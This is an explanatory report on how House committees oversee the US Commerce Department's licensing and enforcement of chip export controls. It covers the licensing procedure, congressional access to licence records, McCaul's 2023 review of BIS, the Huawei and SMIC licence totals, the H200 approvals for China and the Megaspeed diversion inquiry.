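# House oversight of US chip export licensing and enforcement

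## How BIS licenses exports and what House committees can demand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of civilian goods with military uses. Advanced computer chips and the machines that make them are now the most contested of those goods. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. Since 2020, leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee have argued that BIS approves too many sales to China and punishes too few violations. The new House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party joined them in 2023.

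Congressional oversight matters more at BIS than at most agencies. ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section and the one after it, exempts nearly all of BIS's export-control work from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually lets outsiders comment on draft rules or challenge an agency in court. ECRA also keeps licence files confidential. Apart from the companies involved, Congress is almost the only outsider with a right to see how BIS decided a particular case.

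### One application, from filing to decision

Whether an American company needs a licence to export a product depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS publishes the items it controls in the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips are on the list, and a company needs a licence to sell them to a data-centre operator in China. Goods that are under BIS's authority but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and can mostly be exported without a licence.

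Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which listed exports need a licence, and for many of them the requirement also covers EAR99 goods. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, since 2020. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, but that list does not by itself bar exports.

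The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control some goods made outside the United States. An item made abroad falls under US export law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of technologies and its own destinations or buyers. BIS wrote one for Huawei in 2020 and another for advanced computing chips in 2022. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American tools, so a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a US licence.

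The company files electronically. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations that governs licensing, gives BIS nine days for an initial review, starting when it registers the application in its processing system. BIS can ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense concentrates on items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear items. State is concerned with most categories, including crime control and sanctions. A department can also waive its review of whole types of application.

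After referral, each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the interdepartmental Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce appointee, hears the recommendations and then decides alone. The regulation allows the chair 14 days, while *Operating Committee (OC)*, a short public description from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives 14 days as an average. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and an official in a Senate-confirmed post must make the appeal. That committee has 11 days to decide by majority vote. The head of a dissenting department then has five days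 to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes within 11 days. A department that still disagrees has five days to take the matter to the President. With nine days for initial processing and 30 for review, these steps add up to 90 days, the regulation's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President.

The 90 days can stretch considerably because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, a foreign government considers giving assurances, or US officials carry out a timely check on the buyer. In the Senate Banking Committee's release *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (30 July 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had reportedly stopped issuing timely licences.

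Commerce can lose a vote at either of the upper levels, but only if another department cares enough about a shipment to escalate the dispute. The other departments may never see a sale if BIS decides on its own that it needs no licence. Michael McCaul, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 and 2024, listed this among his complaints in his review of BIS, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarised in *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report on 90-Day Review of BIS* (2024). Applicants have a different complaint, which a former chair of the Operating Committee explained in writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They learn the outcome of a dispute but not the details of the departments' objections.

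### What the outcomes mean

An approved licence permits a company to ship particular goods to named parties for a stated use, up to a set quantity and dollar value. It normally lasts four years. BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application voids it from the start. The company does not have to use it. When McCaul published totals for licences covering Huawei and SMIC in 2021, BIS answered that approved applications did not necessarily represent actual shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS*.

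Before denying a license application, BIS sends the company a notice of its intent to deny, explaining the legal basis and any changes that might allow approval. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise by the 45th day, the denial becomes final, and the company has another 45 days to appeal.

BIS returns an application "without action", neither approving nor denying it, when the application has a serious deficiency that BIS has been unable to get corrected. If the applicant resubmits, BIS treats it as a new application and the review period starts over. These returns make it harder to measure how lenient BIS is. If BIS approves 70 applications out of 100, denies ten and returns 20, its approval rate is 70 per cent of applications filed or 87.5 per cent of those decided.

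BIS decides each licence application under a review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the item, the user and the risk of diversion (the goods ending up with someone the licence does not cover) without favouring either outcome. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and the applicant has to overcome it. BIS may still approve a sale under this presumption, which may cover only some of the items a company on the Entity List wants to buy. According to Mayer Brown's summary, McCaul's review objected that for Huawei the presumption covered only items capable of supporting 5G mobile networks, and for SMIC only items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, the more advanced generations. McCaul wanted a flat policy of denial for national-security items going to China. Because the Entity List gives a review policy for each company, being on the list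 does not by itself mean BIS will refuse a given sale.

### Two committees with unequal powers

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) assign to the full committee both oversight and legislation on the Commerce Department's work under ECRA, including licensing policy. ECRA also requires the President to give this committee and the Senate Banking Committee advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons for them. The House committee can take up a bill on any of these matters, amend it and report it to the full House.

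The House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which created the Select Committee, gives it no legislative jurisdiction and no authority to act on a bill or resolution. Members can still introduce bills under their own names, but another committee has to take them up. In most other respects, the Select Committee has the powers of a standing committee. The House renewed it for the current Congress on the same terms in *H. Res. 5* (2025), with a mandate reworded to cover policy recommendations on countering threats from the Chinese Communist Party and a deadline of 31 December 2026 for its reports.

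That renewal expires with the current Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House. In a 9 November statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Republican chair John Moolenaar appealed for the committee's work to continue. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel argue for keeping it, though they concede that it has no jurisdiction and overlaps with Foreign Affairs and other committees. They think it has been able to give other committees a head start, for instance on rules for American investment abroad, because it doesn't have to spend time marking up bills. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair Foreign Affairs, would rather bring it under his own committee, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

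### From letters to legislation

Most inquiries begin with a letter. Any member can send one, which takes some staff time, and BIS or a company can answer it late, vaguely or not at all. A briefing, in which officials explain themselves privately to members or staff, takes little more time and needs the agency's consent. Officials tend to be franker in briefings than in public, but the committee gets little that it can quote.

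A hearing puts officials on the record. The chair calls it, usually with a week's notice, and it is open to the public unless a majority votes to close it. In the Foreign Affairs Committee, each member gets five minutes, including the witness's answers. That is enough time to get a commitment but far too little to go through a licence file, whose contents could not be disclosed in an open session anyway. The rules also allow longer blocks of questioning. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* allows blocks of up to an hour, split equally between the two parties.

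Committees that want detail use transcribed interviews, in which a witness who has agreed to come is questioned behind closed doors and recorded word for word. Such interviews are part of the Nvidia inquiry of late 2026. They take days of preparation and a negotiation with the witness's lawyers over scope. A committee chair can instead compel testimony by ordering a deposition, after consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Under H. Res. 5, the witness may bring two personal lawyers to a deposition but nobody from a government agency, so a BIS official would have to answer without Commerce's lawyers in the room. The resolution's deposition provision names standing committees and the Intelligence Committee but not the Select Committee, which has to rely on the clause in its charter that gives it a standing committee's authorities.

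A subpoena compels testimony or documents. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that a House committee authorises one by a vote with a majority present, unless it has delegated the power to its chair. The Select Committee has delegated it to Moolenaar, so he can issue a subpoena without a vote. Only the full House can authorise enforcement. It can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but prosecution falls to the Justice Department, which has generally declined to charge officials who withheld material on a president's instructions. The House can also sue, but a civil suit can easily outlast the two-year Congress that brought it.

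Spending conditions put more pressure on an agency. Congress can withhold part of its budget until a report arrives, or forbid it to spend money on a particular action. The Appropriations Committee writes those provisions, rather than either of the two committees, and the Senate and the President have to agree to the bill. Withholding money is also an awkward way to pressure BIS, since a cut would affect the licensing officers and investigators whom critics want to do more.

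Legislation is the slowest tool, but the only one that lastingly changes what BIS must do. The Foreign Affairs Committee can report a bill only when a majority of its members are present. Both chambers must then pass it, and the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Sponsors often try to attach their text to the annual National Defense Authorization Act because Congress reliably passes it.

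### Who may see a licence file

ECRA's rule on disclosing information, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), treats the public and Congress differently. BIS must withhold from the public licence applications, anything else it obtains in connection with them, the licences themselves, its decisions and any evidence from an investigation. This material is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce can release it only after determining that release is in the national interest.

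Congress can still get the same material from BIS. Under the U.S. Code provision, any information obtained under the export regulations "shall be made available" to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when its chair or ranking minority member asks. The request doesn't require a vote, and the ranking minority member doesn't need anyone's permission to make it. Other members, even those on the committee, have no such right.

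Foreign Affairs clearly qualifies. Whether the Select Committee does is debatable. It has no legislative jurisdiction, but its charter makes it a committee of the House "for all purposes of law or rule" and authorizes it to investigate subjects including China's technology.

A committee that receives licensing files, and each of its members, may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A chair can obtain records alone but needs that determination to release confidential ones lawfully, and a subcommittee cannot make it. The restriction covers information "submitted on a confidential basis", which leaves some room to argue about whether it applies to totals that BIS compiles itself. Brian Mast has released licence records since becoming chair of Foreign Affairs in 2025.

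Warren used the provision in July 2026 as ranking minority member. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, she demanded six sets of records about a January 2025 rule on contract chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS had written the rule after Huawei used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. Warren argued that the rule had lost its force when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a separate worldwide licence requirement that it depended on. She wanted the licence data, company reports and BIS correspondence that would show whether anyone was still applying the rule. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) presented the request as one that BIS had a legal duty to meet, and the provision's text supports this. But the provision contains no timetable, and Warren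 set the 7 August deadline herself. It also contains no penalty for an agency that fails to comply, and a ranking member whose request goes unanswered cannot issue a subpoena without the majority's help.

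## Obtaining and reading the licensing records

On 9 November 2020 Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for BIS's licensing records on China. He wanted a quarterly report on each application under the rules for military users, for companies on the Entity List and for foreign-made goods. The report was to list each application's applicant, item, estimated value and decision, and the buyer's name in English and Chinese characters. McCaul also asked which other departments BIS had consulted and what US officials had found when they inspected buyers' premises.

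BIS sent its first batch on 18 May 2021, more than six months later and under a new administration. It covered only Huawei and SMIC, although McCaul had asked about every Chinese company on the Entity List. In a letter of 13 January 2023 to Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo, McCaul (2023) complained about the response to later requests. A March 2022 request for monthly decisions on SMIC had produced a two-page reply in December and no licensing data. BIS had never answered his written questions from a July 2022 hearing. A request about the new controls on AI chips had produced a short letter and 13 "is informed" letters, the notices BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain sales.

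By January 2023 McCaul chaired the committee. He gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) until 27 January to answer everything outstanding and threatened "compulsory process", which in practice means a subpoena. A second batch of data arrived on 31 January. ECRA had given him the same right to the records while he was in the minority, but he had received no more licensing data in the 20 months after May 2021. Once he could threaten a subpoena, the data took 18 days to arrive. Manual data collection may explain part of the earlier delay. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) states that staff had collected such data largely by hand, from a system that dated mainly from 2006.

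### Licences for Huawei, SMIC and other listed companies

In October 2021 the committee, then under a Democratic majority, voted to release the Huawei and SMIC totals at McCaul's request, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. In early 2023 McCaul released totals for all listed Chinese companies, with the support of Gregory Meeks, by then the committee's senior Democrat. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* details the 2021 totals. The fullest account of the 2023 totals is *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*, by the Reuters journalist Freifeld (2023).

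| Applications involving | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 113 ($61.4bn) | 2 ($57m) | 48 ($29.8bn) |
| SMIC, Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 188 ($41.9bn) | 1 ($57m) | 17 ($1.2bn) |
| All listed Chinese companies, Jan–Mar 2022 | 192 (over $23bn) | 19 | 31 |

McCaul summarised the first two rows by saying that BIS had approved $100 billion of licences and denied less than 1 per cent of applications. The denial rate is right, since three denials out of 369 outcomes is 0.8 per cent. But BIS returned another 65 applications, including 29 per cent of the applications for Huawei.

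Some returns are effectively refusals. Foley Hoag's lawyers thought that some applicants had asked for their applications back because officials opposed them. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) notes that BIS also returns an application when a licence exception applies or when the item is outside Commerce's jurisdiction. In those cases the company may be free to ship. BIS turned down between 1 and 31 per cent of the Huawei applications, depending on how many returns were effectively refusals, and the published totals do not narrow the range. In 2021 BIS also objected that the totals left out pending applications it was about to deny, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021).

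The dollar figures need even more careful reading because they are upper limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) points out that exporters estimate up to four years of sales in advance and that many licences go partly unused. A listed company may also be only an intermediary in the sale.

The foreign direct product rule inflated the totals further for Huawei. From August 2020 it extended licensing to foreign-made consumer goods that BIS had never controlled, and the approved items included office furniture and exercise equipment. The rule also covers items that Huawei will never receive. For example, an American company needs a licence to supply test equipment to a foreign customer if it knows the customer will use the equipment to make products for Huawei.

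Adding the two companies' figures together may also count some licences twice. Foley Hoag puts the single SMIC denial at $57,408,000 and the two Huawei denials at $57,408,002. The most likely explanation is that one application named both companies and BIS counted it under each. If approved applications overlapped in the same way, the combined total of about $100 billion is too high.

BIS also had a reasonable answer on approval rates. It publishes its review policy for each listed company, so exporters mostly apply for licenses they expect to get. A strict policy that everyone understands could therefore produce a high approval rate, but this doesn't settle whether the policy was strict enough. BIS attributed the more permissive treatment of "well-known" companies to policies it had inherited from the first Trump administration. McCaul had already argued, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's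 *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*, that Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, had the authority to update its licensing policies.

The approvals were less innocuous than BIS suggested. Freifeld found that 115 of the 192 approved licences from early 2022, or 60 per cent, included controlled technology. BIS described the licences as primarily for low-technology EAR99 goods and other items that raised no significant security concern.

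In 2024, after giving the data to the committee, BIS published a longer series covering 2018 to 2023. It had approved 2,641 applications involving listed Chinese companies, worth about $335 billion, and classed another 1,293, worth $545 billion, as "denied, revoked, or RWA" (returned without action). By value, 62 per cent did not go through. That figure may overstate how strict BIS was, because it combines denials with returns, including any for goods that needed no licence, and relies on the same inflated estimates that BIS had warned against when McCaul used them.

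### McCaul's review

At an Atlantic Council event in October 2022, McCaul had promised a 90-day review of BIS if he became chairman, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. One of the review's main purposes was to decide whether Commerce should keep running export controls. He published the results on 7 December 2023, eleven months into his chairmanship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) announced his conclusion that BIS had allowed a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under Communist Party control. In the report, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) reposted in January, he blamed BIS's place inside a department that promotes exports, but he did not formally recommend moving it.

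The review drew on BIS data, interviews with unnamed current and former officials, press reports and a few named critics. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, thought the bureau saw itself more as an export promoter than as a security regulator. The review relied most heavily on Steve Coonen, who had spent nearly 14 years as an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration. Its footnotes cite a paper he published in May 2023 for many of the figures on approvals and inspections. The paper's publisher was China Tech Threat, which campaigns for tighter controls on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). Coonen wrote that his sole motive was to reform "a broken system". His experience makes him a valuable witness, but the review includes few independent checks of his figures.

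The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members, reported that nearly 98 per cent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a licence in 2020. These exports were legal because the rules either required no licence for that item and buyer or allowed an exception. BIS decided no applications for these sales, so the figure does not show that it decides applications leniently. It better supports the complaint that the rules let most listed items go to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

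Companies that did need a licence usually got one. BIS approved nearly 90 per cent of applications to export listed items to China in 2021. It approved 85 per cent of applications for all destinations in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The years differ, but China does not appear to have faced a noticeably higher refusal rate than other destinations. For technology controlled on national-security grounds, the approval rate for China was above 95 per cent. The regulations contributed much to these high rates by setting a general policy of approval for buyers who claimed to be civilian.

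McCaul's staff also learned that BIS had approved a licence for a company placed on the Entity List for its role in the repression in Xinjiang, despite a presumption of denial. Commerce and Defense had argued that the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing, while State had misgivings. No statute or regulation defines the presumption, so Congress could not show that anyone had broken it. The case fits poorly with the review's broader picture of Commerce overriding the security agencies, because the Pentagon sided with Commerce.

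For that broader picture, the staff used figures from the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, decides disputed applications alone. Decisions without consensus rose from 112 in fiscal 2017 to 179 in fiscal 2019, and over the three years the chair went against the majority of departments 60 times. McCaul's staff worried that Commerce was abusing its position, but the share of disputed cases in which the chair overrode the majority fell from 16 to 13 per cent. The figures also don't show whether the chair was approving sales that the other departments opposed or blocking sales that they supported.

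### Inspections and penalties

The review had stronger evidence on end-use checks, the inspections meant to confirm where exported goods have gone. Under a classified 2004 agreement, American officials must request an inspection in China within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they can generally inspect for up to five years. China can refuse, and data McCaul's staff obtained showed that an inspection might take place more than 100 days after the request, which leaves ample time to move equipment.

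Between 2016 and 2021 US officials carried out an average of 55 checks a year in China, against roughly 4,000 active licences. The review gave this as a rate of less than 1.5 per cent, which slightly exaggerates the problem because a licence normally stays active for four years. If about 1,000 of the 4,000 are new each year, 55 annual checks could reach at most one licence in 18 over its lifetime. Even so, BIS relies on the buyer's word for the great majority of licences.

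The main example on penalties was Seagate, an American hard drive maker. In September 2020 it said it was still selling to Huawei without a licence and did not think it needed one, while its competitor Western Digital had stopped. A Senate committee accused Seagate of breaking the rules in October 2021. BIS proposed charges in August 2022 and imposed a $300 million penalty in April 2023, payable over five years, for more than $1 billion of sales. Some observers told McCaul's staff that a company might reasonably risk a fine of that size. Whether they are right depends on Seagate's profit from the sales, which the review does not give. The delay of two and a half years between Seagate's statement and the penalty is harder to defend. Criminal cases are rarer still, according to the review, because prosecutors must prove the violation was wilful.

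The review also described BIS as lacking basic resources. A former official recalled that during their time there, only one employee was proficient in Mandarin.

### Replies to the review

*Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by AJOT, reports that BIS did not respond to a request for comment on the review. However, the explanation that accompanied BIS's 2024 data amounts to a reply. BIS argued that requiring a licence is useful even when the licence is approved, because officials see the sale and can attach conditions. It also argued that where China can buy a comparable product elsewhere, a refusal may achieve little and cost American companies revenue that pays for research. BIS added that its approach had changed. It had increased the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List from 218 to 787, and since October 2022 it had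 controlled exports of advanced chips to the whole of China.

The most important disagreement is over the argument about foreign competitors, which McCaul had challenged in his written questions of July 2022. He wrote that even if a product existed abroad, the foreign government or company might not be willing to sell it to China, and the product might be of lower quality. He asked BIS for its assessments of individual products, which would have been the way to test both positions.

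Government auditors have since partly supported each side. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) examined how licensing officers checked the parties, the classification of the goods and the stated use before approving exports to China. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the approval process was adequate, but BIS had not done enough to prevent unauthorised releases of technology and software. McCaul's standard was higher than checking that an application is in order, since he doubted that Chinese buyers would keep to the use they stated. GAO, Congress's audit agency, came closer to his complaint about the other departments when it found that BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant information. Officials from those departments said BIS had sometimes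 removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that these conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

Exporters had different worries. The law firm Kelley Drye warned in *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach* that majority voting on the Operating Committee would probably make favourable decisions harder to get. Companies surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that reviews were taking longer and that they could see less of what was happening to their applications. Transport Topics reported that members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average for all applications in fiscal 2023 had been 38 days.

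### The H200 licences

The next large disclosure concerned a policy that the second Trump administration had deliberately loosened. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip that is older than its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Under a BIS rule that followed in January 2026, companies that meet additional national-security requirements get case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips, such as AMD's MI325X. Companies that don't meet them still face a presumption of denial. Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips remain off limits.

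On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish records of the resulting applications, and Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as chair, released them the same day. The records named individual buyers, unlike McCaul's releases, which gave only totals. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called them the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

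That is about 26 per cent of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took it as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". To Meeks, BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". The percentage is not enough to show which of them is right. It is a share of chips, so it is not comparable with the 69 per cent approval rate for Huawei, which is a share of applications. And because a licence sets a maximum, a company has good reason to request more chips than it expects to sell. The committee also said that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application. If so, the rating could not have helped officials tell safe buyers from risky ones.

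Of the approved chips, 150,000 were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent. In *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, former US official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China. However, the 31 per cent is a share of approvals, and as of 11 May the records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped". The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so officials could not have considered the listing in those cases.

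Some chips have arrived since. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If Tencent was one of them, it had received about 7 per cent of its allowance. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, but said it had since stopped shipping the H200 there. The analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the low sales to Beijing, which had not authorised imports. If he is right, the gap between approvals and deliveries is not evidence that BIS was being careful.

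Mast was more alarmed by two smaller companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. He called them suspected "smuggling fronts", though he did not say whether BIS had approved any sales involving them.

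## Pressing BIS over Huawei, SMIC and Nvidia's customers

While Michael McCaul was collecting licensing totals, he and his colleagues also wrote letters pressing BIS to treat particular companies more harshly. BIS eventually did some of what they asked, but the letters were rarely the only reason. BIS was often already working on the measure or acted only after an embarrassing press story.

### Huawei and SMIC in 2023

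On 28 February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the licensing policy for Huawei was still "under assessment". McCaul responded on 6 March with a letter asking six questions (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). He asked whether BIS had stopped issuing new Huawei licences, whether it would revoke or renew existing ones, how many remained, how long they would last and what they were worth. He quoted ECRA's provision on congressional access and asked for answers within ten days.

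Reuters had reported on 31 January that BIS had stopped granting licences for Huawei, so McCaul's letter about the halt cannot have caused it. His questions about existing licences mattered more, because suppliers that already held four-year licences could have kept shipping to Huawei long after BIS stopped granting new ones.

In late August Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, which was more advanced than the export controls were meant to allow. Ten Republicans wrote to Estevez on 14 September, in a second letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). McCaul and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the Select Committee, signed it, as did the chairs of Armed Services and of Energy and Commerce. They argued that the phone suggested a violation because American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, SMIC could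 need a US licence to supply Huawei with a chip made on American tools, even though both companies are Chinese.

The letter made seven demands. Four concerned BIS's own powers:

- put all subsidiaries of both companies on the Entity List, with a foreign direct product rule attached
- refuse all licences for Huawei
- refuse all licences for SMIC, and end its licence exceptions
- revoke every existing licence for either company

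The signatories also wanted sanctions blocking the two companies from the US financial system, a ban on imports of SMIC's chips, and criminal charges against executives. Those measures depended largely on the President, the Treasury and the Justice Department, so BIS could not have met all their demands on its own.

Three weeks later, on 6 October, McCaul and Gallagher bypassed BIS and wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presenting SMIC as a case study in BIS's failures (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). BIS had given SMIC trusted-customer status in 2007, relaxed controls on some chipmaking tools in 2015 and written a licensing policy full of loopholes in 2020. BIS made those decisions under three presidents, including Donald Trump, so they are better evidence that it has long been lenient than that it was defying the Biden White House.

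McCaul and Gallagher's first demand was that BIS update its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and tools. BIS did so on 17 October, eleven days later. The new rules ran to hundreds of pages and BIS had been preparing them for months, so the letter can have had little influence on them. They also demanded that BIS require licences for cloud computing, which lets Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing them. BIS asked for public comments on the problem but did not impose the requirement.

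The letter also accused BIS of ignoring its own deadline for the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose trustworthiness US officials could not confirm. Under BIS policy, a company that does not allow an end-use check within 60 days should move to the Entity List. In August 2023 BIS had instead removed 27 companies that had spent an average of 728 days on the Unverified List. BIS said officials had finally completed the checks, which is a good reason to remove a company but does not explain why BIS let the deadline pass so many times.

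### The licences BIS revoked

At a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in March 2024, Estevez said SMIC had "potentially" broken US rules by making the chip for Huawei, but he would not discuss whether BIS was investigating. BIS announced no penalty against SMIC over the chip before the Biden administration left office.

The committees had more success with Huawei's licences. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republican lawmakers called on BIS to revoke the company's remaining licences. On 7 May the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked "certain licenses". Intel and Qualcomm lost permission to sell some products to Huawei. BIS later said it had revoked eight Huawei licences that year.

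Of the demands concerning Huawei, this one matches BIS's action most closely. The ten Republicans had asked for revocation eight months earlier, and the laptop gave BIS an obvious reason to reconsider. Commerce attributed the decision to its continuing assessment of threats. Revocation would also cost less by then, at least for Qualcomm, which had already told investors that it expected its chip sales to Huawei to end soon. By the time BIS revoked the licences, the trade had shrunk and Huawei was increasingly able to use its own chips.

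The Select Committee sent a bipartisan letter in October 2024, and in November McCaul demanded checks on all of SMIC's plants. On 2 December BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and imposed new controls on chipmaking tools. A package of that size takes months to negotiate with other departments and allied governments, so the October and November letters probably did little to shape it. Years of congressional complaints about SMIC may have made the package easier to approve.

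### Toolmakers and contract chipmakers

Much of the Select Committee's influence comes from its investigations. In October 2025 the committee published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the five companies that dominate chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The five companies sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese customers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of their combined sales. The committee recommended controls on all of China instead of selected companies, and closer alignment with Japan and the Netherlands, whose looser rules had allowed some sales that American companies could not make.

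These sales were legal, so the report is evidence of how much BIS's rules allowed, not of how well BIS enforced them. Some of the growth since 2022 may reflect stockpiling, since Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy tools before the next round of controls. A Tokyo Electron executive said in 2025 that sales to China had begun to fall, partly because of new rules. Even so, controls meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking had coincided with a large increase in China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

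BIS had meanwhile tightened the rules for foundries, or contract chipmakers, which may not know who is behind an order. Under its January 2025 rule, issued after Huawei used shell companies to order chips from TSMC, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a powerful AI processor. For some newer designers, the foundry must also collect customer information and report it to BIS.

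The rule makes the foundry and the packager responsible for checks that BIS could hardly perform itself, but it is only useful if BIS reads the reports and follows up. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, requested records to find out whether it does. John Moolenaar, a Republican, shared the concern and raised foundries' customer checks in a letter the following month.

### Megaspeed

The largest inquiry so far concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. It had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter that senators sent to Commerce, State and the White House on 11 November 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. They also suspect that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence.

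Senator Tom Cotton had already asked Commerce, on 13 October 2025, to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies. Cotton (2025) relied on a *New York Times* report describing near-empty offices and a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. BIS had by then been investigating for about a year. A joint statement of 16 November 2026 from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) dates the start of the case to 2024. Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and in June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

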